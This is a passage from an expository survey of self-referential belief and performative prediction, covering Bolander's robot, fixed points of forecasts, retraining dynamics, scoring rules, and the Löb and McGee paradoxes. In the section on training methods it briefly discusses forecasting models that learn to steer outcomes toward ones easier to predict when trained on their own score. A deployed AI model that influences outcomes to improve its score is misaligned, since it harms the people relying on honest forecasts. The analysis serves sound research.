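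Allowing random answers gave the liar machine a consistent probability, but it also means that A, B and C no longer have a unique solution. The 2013 reflection principle also permits credences of 1/2 in all three, with uncertainty about infinitesimals in place of random answers. Neither theory ranks the two solutions, but they differ in accuracy. The total expected squared error is 0 for the original solution and 0.75 for the one that assigns 1/2 to all three. A designer could therefore add a rule that prefers the more accurate solution. For the self-fulfilling sentence, that rule would exclude 1/2 but would not choose between 0 and 1.

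### Bolander's dependency graphs

A designer can also try to find out in advance which self-referring beliefs are safe. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, works this out for agents that store their knowledge as sentences. One of his examples is a robot that knows the positions of three blocks. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, so it has to recognise that it knows nothing about that block. But "I know nothing about the striped block" is itself a statement about the striped block, so it is false if the robot knows it.

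Bolander draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each sentence to every sentence on which its value directly depends. The arrows go

- from "not φ" to φ;
- from "φ and ψ" to φ and to ψ;
- from a general statement to each of its instances;
- from "I know φ" to φ.

A sentence is self-referential if following the arrows from it can lead back to it. Bolander proves that if every path from a sentence ends, the sentence has a value in a least fixed point like Kripke's. This is because a sentence without a value there must have an arrow to another sentence without a value, which must have an arrow to a third, and so on, forming a path that never ends.

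The test checks for endless paths because a paradox does not need a loop. Löwe discusses Stephen Yablo's example of an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. If any sentence is true, all the later ones are false. But that makes the next sentence true as well as false, since everything after it is false. So no sentence can be true, but if they are all false, the first one is true, which is again a contradiction. No sentence refers to itself, even indirectly, but the paths never end.

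In the robot's language, every arrow leads to a simpler sentence except the arrow from "I know φ", because the robot can use a short name for a complicated sentence. Bolander shows that every endless path goes through infinitely many general statements about what the robot knows, such as "I know nothing about the striped block". He can therefore keep classical logic and the usual principles about knowledge, including "If I know φ, then φ", without contradiction if the robot applies these principles only to sentences that do not directly generalise over what it knows. The principles remain consistent if we add sentences that do, as long as each generalisation covers only sentences that contain no such generalisations.

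The robot can then safely reason with "I know no basic fact about the striped block", where a basic fact is a simple statement such as "The striped block is on the floor", or its negation. The new sentence is not a basic fact, so it does not apply to itself and its truth value no longer depends on whether the robot knows it. Bolander therefore removes the arrow that would complete the loop. The restriction to basic facts also excludes what the robot knows by logic alone, such as that the striped block is either on the floor or not on the floor. Without the restriction, the robot would always count as knowing something about the block.

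This safety has a cost. Bolander's theorems cover a robot's belief that its simple beliefs do not contradict one another, but not the more general belief that none of its beliefs do. (Bolander himself later moved to propositional modal logic, as he told MIRI, and an agent using that logic cannot generalise over its beliefs at all.)

The graph also does not show what a sentence says about the sentences it refers to. The graph for A, B and C has loops, so these sentences fail the test even though they have a solution. If we change C to "A is true and B is true", the arrows stay the same but the three sentences become paradoxical, because C now has the same truth value as B, while B says that C is false. A test based only on the arrows therefore cannot accept the original three sentences and reject the new ones.

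### When a unique solution is enough

Groundedness prevents an agent from holding a belief only because it holds it. This is a good reason to withhold a verdict on the truth-teller, but it is less convincing for A, B and C. In 1988 Michael Kremer proposed that the plain facts and the meanings of the other words should determine which sentences are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the supervenience of semantics. Choosing a value for the truth-teller violates it, but accepting the solution for A, B and C does not, since the facts allow only one. (Yaqūb rejects the principle. He argues that revision has to start from some hypothesis about what is true, and that the plain facts do not determine this hypothesis.)

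The Kripkean can reply that the argument for the solution assumed that each sentence is either true or false, which is unsafe to assume for circular sentences. One example is "This sentence is false or the bridge is safe". It cannot be false, because its first half would then be true, making the whole sentence true. If it is true, its first half is false, so the bridge must be safe. An agent that accepts any unique solution would conclude that the bridge is safe even if it didn't know the bridge's state, and the same reasoning would work for any bridge.

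Kripke's construction avoids this mistake. If the bridge is safe, the sentence is true, and if the bridge is unsafe, the sentence has no truth value, like the liar sentence. The sentence gives the agent no information about the bridge. *On abstract F-systems* (2020) represents sentences about falsity as a graph. There too, sentences that refer to no others get their values from outside the model, so the same graph can be fully grounded for some of these values and not for others.

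This suggests a rule between the two positions. The agent would take the outside facts as given and accept a circular solution only if there is exactly one solution for each way those facts might turn out. A, B and C pass because they do not depend on outside facts. The sentence about the bridge fails because it has no solution if the bridge is unsafe. For a small set of circular sentences, a program can check the rule by trying every assignment for each possible set of facts.

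For a given use, the most important question is whether the fact would change if the belief did. Designers can test this by varying the prediction and observing the outcome. If the prediction brings about the outcome, as with the reversed light, a lack of independent support does not make it wrong, and people still have to decide which outcome they want. If the fact does not depend on the belief, as with the door and the bridge, the agent needs outside evidence. For example, an AI system might believe that its safety checks work because those same checks approved the belief. This belief is consistent, but it would also be consistent if the checks approved everything, so someone has to test the checks on cases where the right answer is already known.

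## Whether repeated re-prediction settles

Even when exactly one prediction is correct, a forecaster still has to find it. The obvious method is to announce a number, observe how often the event then happens, announce that frequency instead, and repeat. Whether this works depends on the circuit. The gentle circuit is the earlier one that turns the light on with chance r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p and has its fixed point at 0.5625. The steep circuit uses

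r(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p,

except that the chance is 1 where this formula exceeds 1 and 0 where it is negative. Its only fixed point is 0.5.

| Update | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle circuit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.684 | 0.490 | 0.606 | 0.536 |
| Steep circuit | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.725 | 0.1625 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the gentle circuit, the forecasts converge to 0.5625. On the steep circuit, they start only 0.1 away from the correct forecast of 0.5, but move away from it and then alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

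### The slope condition

Each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope of the response function. On the gentle circuit the slope is −0.6, so each update overshoots the fixed point but leaves 60% of the previous distance. After ten updates, less than 1% of the original distance remains. On the steep circuit the slope is −1.5, and the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.3375 before the forecasts reach the ends of the scale.

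Oesterheld and colleagues note that a slope that stays between −1 and 1 by some margin ensures a single fixed point and makes updates converge to it from every starting point. If the slope is between −1 and 1 only at the fixed point, updates converge to it from nearby. At a slope of exactly −1, as with Alice's insecure boss, the forecasts neither approach the fixed point nor move away from it. For example, a credence of 0.3 leads to 0.7, which leads back to 0.3.

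When there are several fixed points, the slopes determine which of them repeated updating can reach. In the example of the newspaper's AI and the bank run, the slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 1/10, 1.225 at 3/5 and 0.64 at 9/10. A newspaper that first publishes 0.59 and keeps updating ends up at 1/10, while one that starts at 0.61 ends up at 9/10, so a small difference in the first forecast can determine whether the bank probably survives.

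### Averaging old and new forecasts

A forecaster on the steep circuit can restore convergence by moving only part of the way towards the new value:

new forecast = (1 − w)p + w × r(p),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the response function has slope s, this rule multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − w + ws. With s = −1.5 and w = 1/2 the factor is −0.25, and the forecasts run 0.6, 0.475, 0.506, 0.498. Even a forecaster already caught in the cycle escapes, because the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5. The weight must be below 0.8 here, since a larger one overshoots too far.

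A small enough weight works for any negative slope. No weight works for a slope above 1, such as the one at 3/5 in the bank example, because averaging then only slows the movement away. Averaging also cannot create a fixed point, so for the original light, which turns on exactly when the announced probability is below 1/2, the forecasts end up within w/2 of 1/2 but keep moving.

Small weights can also make a forecaster stop too early. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the usual practice of stopping once a model's changes fall below some threshold. With a weight of 0.001, the changes are always tiny, even when the forecast is wrong. Comparing the forecast with the observed frequency is a better test.

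Machine-learning engineers also often damp training by penalizing large predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) works out the effect for a linear response. With squared error and a penalty of size d, each round of retraining produces r(p) ÷ (1 + d), so retraining converges if the slope of r is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. A penalty of 1 makes the steep circuit converge, but to a forecast of 0.357, at which the light turns on with chance 0.714.

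Hardt does not regard the shifted fixed point as a serious problem, because it can still rank alternatives correctly. A video platform, for example, may only need to rank its videos by predicted watch time. For someone who needs a probability, 0.357 is badly wrong. Hardt also shows how to calculate the true fixed point from two successive updates, even if the process diverges. In the steep sequence 0.6, 0.35, 0.725, the first change is −0.25 and the second is 0.375. Dividing the second by the first gives the slope, −1.5. The constant is then 0.35 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.25, and solving p = 1.25 − 1.5p gives 0.5. This works only if the response is linear and does not change between rounds.

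### Cycles in the theories of truth and credence

A revision theorist treats the steep circuit's cycle as a result rather than a malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory aims to model the unstable reasoning that the liar produces, not to block it. Campbell-Moore's general framework allows any function on a space of hypotheses as a revision rule, so a hypothesis can be a single forecast and the rule can be r. Every revision sequence for the gentle circuit then approaches 0.5625, and a limit rule that respects convergence sets the forecast to exactly 0.5625 at stage ω. For the steep circuit, every sequence that does not start at 0.5 enters the cycle. A list of fixed points would miss this difference because each circuit has exactly one.

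Kripke's construction cannot cycle, because it only adds verdicts. A counterpart for forecasts would start with the whole range from 0 to 1 and in each round keep only the values that r gives for forecasts in the current range. On the gentle circuit, the range narrows to 0.3–0.9, then 0.36–0.72, then 0.468–0.684, and converges to 0.5625. On the steep circuit, r takes every value from 0 to 1, so the range never narrows, and the method avoids the cycle without finding 0.5.

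The reflection theorems guarantee a fixed point, but their proofs don't show how to reach it by updating. When updating fails, a forecaster can still find a fixed point by search if there is a single event and the response is continuous. For example, if the forecaster tries 0.25 and the steep circuit then turns the light on with probability 0.875, there must be a fixed point above 0.25. The forecaster can close in on it by repeatedly halving the interval.

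Finding a fixed point becomes much harder when a model makes many predictions that affect one another. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study a quantity ρ, which for squared error is the most that outcomes can change per unit of change in the predictions. Retraining converges quickly when ρ is well below 1. They prove that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximate fixed point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, even when outcomes respond linearly to predictions. Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for that problem. A larger penalty can push ρ below 1, but they warn that it may eliminate the meaningful fixed points.

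### The best-scoring forecast

The forecasters above try to match the chance of the event. Many forecasters, human or artificial, instead try to get a good score. A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. When the forecast cannot influence the event, a proper rule gives an honest forecast the highest expected score, and a strictly proper rule gives that score only to the honest forecast. Negative squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, which is the usual score in training language models.

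When the forecast influences the event, Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish two standards. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p if the event has chance q.

- A forecast p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, r(p)). This is the best-scoring forecast, given how the world responds to each one.
- A forecast p is performatively stable if no other forecast has a higher expected score against the chance r(p) that p itself produces. Under a strictly proper rule, this means that p = r(p), so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

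Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. The slope is 0.5, and the only fixed point is 0.4.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0, even though a run then happens one time in five. Forecasting 0 calms the depositors and makes the outcome easier to predict, which more than makes up for the inaccuracy. The forecast of 0.4 is stable because, if the chance of a run stayed at 0.4, switching to 0 would raise the expected error to 0.4.

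Changing the scoring rule does not remove the conflict. For every strictly proper rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function whose only fixed point is that point, but under which some other forecast scores higher. They also prove that for a smooth response function drawn at random, under a broad class of distributions, the probability that any such fixed point scores best is zero. The best-scoring forecast can still be close to the chance it produces. On the gentle circuit, the forecast with the lowest squared error is about 0.545, and the light then turns on with chance 0.573. For a single event and squared error, the difference is at most half the steepest slope of the response function.

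For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small, but the rewards become very uneven. A human expert might receive millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the gap averaged 0.10.

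The dispute over Caie's rule also rests on the distinction between the two standards. The rule favours the credences that score best, while Konek and Levinstein's objection to it favours the stable ones.

### Training methods that lead to fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common procedures target stable forecasts because each one improves the forecast while treating the chance of the event as given.

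- Repeated retraining fits each new forecast to the outcomes that the previous one produced. This is the plain updating rule, so it converges under the slope condition.
- Gradient steps move the forecast a little in the direction that would have improved its score on the observed outcome. For squared error and step size η, the average movement is 2η(r(p) − p), which is the averaging rule with w = 2η. On the bank example these steps lead to 0.4.
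- No-regret learning requires an agent's average score to catch up with that of a rival who knows the chance r(p) that each of the agent's forecasts produces. If r is continuous, the agent achieves this exactly when the average gap between p and r(p) shrinks to 0.
- A prediction market publishes an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader with little capital can hardly influence the event, so accuracy matters most to the trader's score. In the bank example, ten equal traders who score by squared error have an equilibrium at 0.389 and a hundred at 0.399, compared with 0 for a single forecaster.

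Small changes to a training method can remove this property. If the gradient includes the forecast's effect on the event, the steps in the bank example lead to 0 instead of 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewards the score can also remove it, as can a search over training settings that keeps the system with the highest accumulated score, even if each system learns by ordinary gradient steps.

Competition between forecasters is another remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters who predict the outcome of each action a decision maker could take, and a decision maker who uses those forecasts to choose one. If the competition is zero-sum, meaning one forecaster's gain in score is always the other's loss, neither has an incentive to influence the decision maker's choice. Only zero-sum competition guarantees this. In a toy experiment, models trained this way did not learn to steer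 outcomes even when the environment rewarded it.

### Jumps and mixtures of forecasts

None of the convergence results above covers the original light, whose response function jumps at 1/2. Such jumps occur wherever people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that assign extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. If the help works, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

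Retraining on only the latest outcome makes forecasts of the light alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all outcomes so far, which is the revision theory's frequency rule, makes the forecasts approach 1/2.

Farina and Perdomo extend stability to mixtures of forecasts to describe what such a process achieves. A forecaster with a mixture draws each forecast at random from a list, and the world responds to the one drawn. The mixture is stable if no single forecast would have had a lower average error on the same outcomes. They prove that the list of forecasts made by any no-regret algorithm gives an approximately stable mixture, with no assumption about how people respond. "No regret" is weaker here than in the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, because the forecaster is compared only with a single unchanging forecast. No forecaster could match a rival who knew the light's response to each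 announcement, since that rival would always be right. For retraining on all past outcomes with squared error, the theorem implies that after 1,000 rounds the mixture's expected error is at most about 0.008 higher than that of the best single forecast.

An equal mixture of 0 and 1 is not stable. Its squared error on the light is always 1, whereas a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. The set {0, 1} passed the test for indeterminate credences, which requires only that the set's members revise to one another, regardless of their accuracy.

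Farina and Perdomo note that for the light, the limiting mixture also has the lowest achievable error. This result depends on the threshold being 1/2. With a threshold of 0.8, announcing 0.79 every time gives a much smaller error than retraining on all past outcomes. A stable mixture also does not make any single announcement correct.

### Models retrained on their own effects

Performative stability is the appropriate standard for a model that engineers retrain on outcomes it helped to cause. Retraining takes the recorded outcomes as given and fits the model to them, so the model stops changing only when it already fits the outcomes it produces. Where people act on cut-offs, such a model may not exist, and the version of the standard for mixtures applies. If the engineers instead choose between models by their total score in use, the best-scoring forecast is the better guide to what they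 will get.

A fixed point that is unstable under retraining has little practical use, because noise in the next batch of data will push the model away from it. Engineers can test for stability by shifting the forecasts slightly and checking whether retraining brings them back.

Stability does not guarantee a good score either. Suppose r(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p. Repeated updates converge to 0.5 from any starting point, but the expected squared error there is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 would halve the error, though each would differ from the resulting chance by 0.125. Neither standard measures whether the outcomes are good for the bank or the pupils.

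Hardt analyses a similar loop, in which language models are trained partly on text from earlier models. If a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed human source, each round multiplies the model's distance from that source by λ. With 90% generated text, about a tenth of the initial distance remains after 22 rounds. With only generated text, every model is a fixed point, as every credence was for the man at the chasm, and retraining never corrects an initial error. If engineers keep all old data and add equal amounts of human and generated text each round, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. These calculations assume enough data for a perfect fit. With limited samples, a model can also lose rare patterns from one round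 to the next. Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour creates a further loop, because the training can change that behaviour.

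## Which rules of self-knowledge each theory gives up

Even after an agent's forecasts have settled, we may want it to satisfy general rules about its own mind: what it knows is true, it is certain of whatever it can prove, and it knows its own credences. Liar-like sentences make even small combinations of such rules contradictory, although each rule sounds harmless by itself.

The shortest contradiction needs only two rules. Factivity is the rule that if the agent knows φ, then φ. Necessitation is the rule that once we have proved φ, we can conclude that the agent knows φ. Let ν be the sentence "The agent does not know ν". If the agent knew ν, then ν would be true by factivity, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know ν. This is ν itself, so we have proved ν, and by necessitation the agent knows ν, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published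 a paradox of this kind in 1960, three years before Montague's theorem about what is knowable.

Credence looks more promising than knowledge. People can be certain of something false, so a theory of credence can drop factivity without losing much.

### Certainty of one's own certainty

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, drop factivity and keep necessitation. Their minimal theory uses classical logic and has a symbol Pr for the agent's credence, which applies to all sentences, including those that contain Pr. Besides ordinary mathematics, it assumes that

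- every sentence has a single credence from 0 to 1;
- the credences in φ and its negation sum to 1;
- Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ and ψ), and this is at least as high as Pr(φ) and Pr(ψ);
- the agent is certain of a sentence of plain mathematics exactly when it is true;
- from a proof of φ, one may conclude that Pr(φ) = 1.

Adding the rule that an agent certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ leads to a contradiction. The proof uses a sentence λ that is true if and only if the agent is not certain of λ.

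1. If Pr(λ) = 1, then not λ. (This is half of the definition of λ.)
2. The agent is certain of line 1. (Necessitation.)
3. If the agent is certain that Pr(λ) = 1, then it is certain of not-λ. (From line 2, since credence 1 carries over to consequences.)
4. If Pr(λ) = 1, then the agent is certain that Pr(λ) = 1. (The added rule.)
5. If Pr(λ) = 1, then Pr(not λ) = 1. (Lines 3 and 4.)
6. Pr(λ) is not 1. (Otherwise, by line 5, the two credences would sum to 2.)
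7. λ. (Line 6 and the definition of λ.)
8. Pr(λ) = 1. (Necessitation.) This contradicts line 6.

The proof applies necessitation to line 7, which depends on the added rule. It therefore shows that the rule cannot be an axiom of which the agent is certain. It does not show that an agent could never happen to follow the rule. Cieśliński and colleagues also test several related rules:

| Rule added to the minimal theory | Result |
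|---|---|
| If certain of φ, then certain of being certain of φ | Inconsistent |
| If not certain of φ, then certain of not being certain of φ | Inconsistent |
| If certain of not being certain of φ, then not certain of φ | Inconsistent |
| If certain of being certain of φ, then certain of φ | Consistent |
| If this theory proves φ, then Pr(φ) = 1 | Inconsistent |
| On the supposition that Pr(φ) = a, the credence in φ is a | Inconsistent |

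Unlike necessitation, which we apply to a proof once we have it, the fifth rule is a general claim, inside the theory, about everything the theory proves. A theory of this strength that contains the rule can prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether the theory could consistently include a conditional version, in which the agent is certain of φ on the supposition that φ is provable.

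The last rule is the version of van Fraassen's principle in which an agent defers to its present credences, and van Fraassen thought it uncontroversial. Suppose the agent gave some positive credence to "Pr(λ) = 1". Conditional on this claim, the rule requires credence 1 in λ, but the claim implies that λ is false. So the agent gives credence 0 to "Pr(λ) = 1", which is equivalent to not-λ, and its credence in λ is 1. This proves that Pr(λ) = 1, so by necessitation the agent is certain that Pr(λ) = 1, even though it gives that claim credence 0. Deference to future credences raises a related problem. If an agent obeys van Fraassen's principle and its credences will not change by tomorrow, it cannot be certain that they won't.

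The philosopher Timothy Williamson had already argued, on grounds unrelated to the liar, that people are not always in a position to know their own states of mind. The inconsistency proofs lead to the same conclusion, but only for a few peculiar sentences. Campbell-Moore keeps a form of introspection by stating it with the truth predicate. The 2013 reflection principle gives up the first rule in the table, as the example "My credence in this sentence is below 1" showed.

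### A rule about zero credence

One might hope to escape by choosing a weaker rule or a weaker logic. Schechter (2023), in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, shows how little room there is. His rule comes from Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is". Let Cr(A) be the rational credence in A. The rule is

Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

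A rational agent gives no credence to "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". In standard probability theory, this amounts to deferring to the rational credence only when that credence is 0. Philosophers who reject stronger forms of deference can usually accept this one.

Let L be a sentence that is provably equivalent to Cr(L) = 0.

1. Cr(L and Cr(L) = 0) = 0. (The rule.)
2. Cr(L and L) = 0. (L and "Cr(L) = 0" are provably equivalent.)
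3. Cr(L) = 0. ("L and L" is equivalent to L.)
4. L. (Line 3 and the definition of L.)
5. Cr(L) is not 0, because we have just proved L. This contradicts line 3.

The proof never assumes that L is either true or false, or supposes something in order to refute it. Most non-classical treatments of the liar reject those steps, so adopting one of their logics is not enough to block the proof. A Kripkean can say that the rule covers only sentences that have a rational credence, and that L has none. Schechter considers this a drawback, because L seems perfectly meaningful. Other options are to arrange credences in a hierarchy like Tarski's, to deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L, or to accept the contradiction. Accepting it does not help with Schechter's variant based on Curry's paradox, which uses a similar rule to derive credence 1 in any sentence.

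An agent that satisfies the 2013 principle obeys Schechter's rule. If its credence in A is positive, it gives no credence to "My credence in A is 0", and if its credence in A is 0, it gives none to any "and" sentence that includes A. Its credence in L is therefore 0, and L is true. But the agent cannot carry out line 4 itself, for the same reason it could not complete Curry's argument. The contradiction arises only for an agent that is certain of the rule, and this agent follows the rule without being certain of it.

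### Credence in one's own reflection principle

The 2013 reflection principle has the same gap between following a principle and believing it. Let P be a coherent assignment that satisfies the principle and gives credence 1 to the axioms of a theory T, and let P⟨·⟩ be the agent's own expression for its credences. Let R be the sentence, in the agent's language, "My credences are coherent, I am certain of the axioms of T, and my credences satisfy the reflection principle". Let G be the sentence "My credence in G is below 1".

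1. P(G) = 1. (If it were below 1, the principle would make the agent certain that P⟨G⟩ is below 1, and so certain of G.)
2. T proves "If R, then P⟨G⟩ = 1". (This is the argument for line 1, carried out in the agent's own language.)
3. T proves "If R, then not G". (G states that P⟨G⟩ is below 1.)
4. P(R) is at most P(not G), which is 0.

The agent is therefore certain that R is false, although R describes it correctly. Because its credence in R is 0, it cannot update on R. Even a small positive credence would let it suppose that R is true, update on it, and so come to trust itself more.

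The agent's error is again infinitesimal. Suppose we loosen the principle by a margin ε, so that whenever a credence is between a and b, the agent need only be more than 1 − ε confident that it is between a − ε and b + ε. However small ε is, the agent is certain of each instance of this looser principle. But this does not make it certain of the general claim a designer would want, which covers all sentences and intervals at once.

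### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory proves "If φ is provable, then φ", it already proves φ. The theorem applies to beliefs as well as proofs. Consider an agent that

- believes whatever follows from these rules;
- draws conclusions, so that if it believes φ and "if φ, then ψ", it also believes ψ;
- believes that it believes φ whenever it believes φ.

Suppose the system also trusts its judgement about a bridge, meaning it believes "If I believe the bridge is safe, then it is safe". Let θ be the sentence "If I believe θ, then the bridge is safe".

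1. The agent reasons that if it believed θ, it would also believe that it believed θ. From these two beliefs it would conclude that the bridge is safe.
2. So it believes "If I believe θ, then I believe that the bridge is safe".
3. Since it trusts its judgement about the bridge, it concludes "If I believe θ, then the bridge is safe". This is θ, so it now believes θ.
4. It also believes that it believes θ, and from this and θ it concludes that the bridge is safe.

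The agent has not inspected the bridge. If it trusts all its beliefs in this way, it will believe everything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1", since a theory that proves its own consistency proves that "0 = 1" is not provable. The theorem also led to the worry about successors in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

In 1980 the philosopher Richmond Thomason used principles of this kind to extend Montague's result from knowledge to belief. An agent that believes a little arithmetic and whose belief predicate satisfies these principles must believe every sentence. Montague and Thomason seemed to show that knowledge and belief should be operators instead of predicates of sentences.

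The computer scientists Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque replied in 1986 that an operator language is safe because it cannot express sentences such as ν and θ, and that the predicate is not at fault. They kept the predicate and restricted the principles about knowledge to sentences that an operator language could also express. The restricted principles are consistent whenever the corresponding operator logic is. The agent can still form other sentences about its knowledge, but it has no general rules for them. Bolander's rules for the robot and the striped block refine this idea by covering more sentences.

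### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, prefers to change the principles, on the grounds that people and advanced artificial agents can reason about self-referential sentences. He shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail once such sentences are allowed:

- S4 and S5, the usual logics of knowledge, include both factivity and the rule that one knows what one knows. The agent therefore knows that its knowledge about any φ is accurate, and by Löb's theorem it knows φ, whatever φ is.
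- KD45, the usual logic of belief, includes the rule that one believes that one has one's beliefs, and also the rule that one never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this second rule, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop the introspection rules. They keep the factivity of knowledge, the consistency of belief and the rule that knowledge implies belief. They also add a condition on belief, which in the stronger logic is that an agent believes φ only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing φ. He rejects the more demanding condition that the agent must believe it knows φ, because this would bring back introspection for belief and, with it, Löb's theorem.

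His counterexamples confirm that Löb's theorem no longer follows from the axioms. But both logics still contain factivity and necessitation for knowledge, and these two rules together lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence ν, even without introspection. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach requires, a logic of knowledge must therefore drop or restrict factivity or necessitation, as well as dropping introspection, to avoid contradiction. The argument about ν does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

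### The Kripke–Feferman and Friedman–Sheard axioms

The choice between factivity and necessitation also divides theories of truth. An axiomatic theory leaves the predicate "true" undefined and states rules for it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, 2005). One well-known system corresponds to Kripke's theory and another to the revision theory.

The Kripke–Feferman axioms (KF) describe Kripke's fixed points in classical logic. They turn the strong Kleene rules into axioms and add that "φ is true" is true exactly when φ is true. A sentence is a gap when neither it nor its negation is true. With an added axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true, KF proves factivity, the rule that if φ is true, then φ.

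KF proves the liar. If the liar were true, then by factivity it would not be true. So it is not true, which is what the liar states. KF therefore proves both the liar and "The liar is not true". Adding necessitation would produce a contradiction, so KF cannot include it. An agent that adopted KF as its own theory would have to assert some sentences that it also says are not true.

The Friedman–Sheard axioms (FS) make truth fully classical. "Not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are, and "Every number is F" is true exactly when "0 is F", "1 is F" and so on are all true. Two rules allow one to pass from a proof of φ to a proof of "φ is true", and back. FS therefore never proves a sentence that it also proves untrue, but it cannot include factivity as a general principle. It still proves the truth schema for every sentence that would have a place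 in Tarski's hierarchy.

*Development Processes* (Gorbow 2025) uses a theorem by the philosopher Volker Halbach that connects FS to revision. The part of FS that allows each of the two rules at most n − 1 times in a proof holds under a hypothesis exactly when that hypothesis could have been reached by n revisions. For example, the axiom about negation holds after one revision, because a revised hypothesis contains everything that holds in an ordinary classical model. Each further use of the rules needs one more revision. Every proof uses the rules finitely many times, so every theorem of FS holds from some finite stage onward in every revision sequence.

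### McGee's theorem

In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee found a flaw in theories of this kind. Prefixing "is true" repeatedly to a sentence M gives an endless list:

- M₀: M.
- M₁: M is true.
- M₂: "M is true" is true.

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence M which states that at least one member of its own list is not true. (*A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) uses Halbach's version of this sentence.) FS proves M as follows:

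1. Suppose M does not hold. Then every member of the list is true.
2. In particular, M₀ is true, so M is true.
3. M₁, M₂ and all later members are true as well. Each of them states that the member before it is true.
4. By the axiom for "every", it is also true that every member of the list is true. This is the negation of M.
5. M and its negation are now both true, which the axiom for "not" forbids. So M holds.

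From this proof of M, necessitation gives a proof that M₀ is true, then that M₁ is true, and so on for each member. FS also proves that some member is not true, which makes it ω-inconsistent. No finite proof in FS reaches a contradiction, but its theorems cannot all hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They hold together only in models with extra "numbers" beyond all of these, and the member that is not true is indexed by one of the extras.

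The axiom for "every" is essential, because it treats a general sentence like an infinitely long "and". Revision shows what goes wrong. The table starts from the hypothesis that no sentence is true, and at a limit stage it keeps the values that have become stable:

| Stage | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not true | not true | not true | not true |
| 1 | true | not true | not true | not true |
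| 2 | true | true | not true | not true |
| 3 | true | true | true | not true |
| ω | true | true | true | true |
| ω + 1 | not true | true | true | true |
| ω + 2 | true | not true | true | true |
| ω + 3 | true | true | not true | true |

At every finite stage some later member is still missing, so M holds. At ω nothing is missing, so M fails, and the next revision removes M₀. The gap then moves one place along the list with each revision and has disappeared again by ω × 2. M thus changes value briefly after each limit stage. Gupta and Belnap's system T#, which ignores such brief changes, counts M as valid and has the same flaw, while T* does not count M as valid.

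Gorbow argues that one can accept FS without believing in extra numbers, because every stage of the revision uses only the ordinary ones. This requires regarding truth as something that changes from stage to stage. But no single stage satisfies all of FS, so this view does not give an agent one consistent set of opinions to hold at a time. An agent that limits in advance how often it uses the two rules avoids this problem, because some stage satisfies the limited theory.

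In *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, Stern (2017) derives the result from Löb's theorem. FS does not contain the introspection rule for truth, "If φ is true, then it is true that φ is true". A sentence is ω-true if it remains true however many times one prefixes "it is true that". With the ω-rule, which allows infinitely many premises, one can prove that if a sentence is ω-true, then it is ω-true that it is ω-true. Löb's theorem therefore applies to ω-truth. Since FS also proves that "0 = 1" is not ω-true, Löb's theorem yields 0 = 1. A theory that gives up introspection for one notion can therefore still face it for another notion defined in terms of the first.

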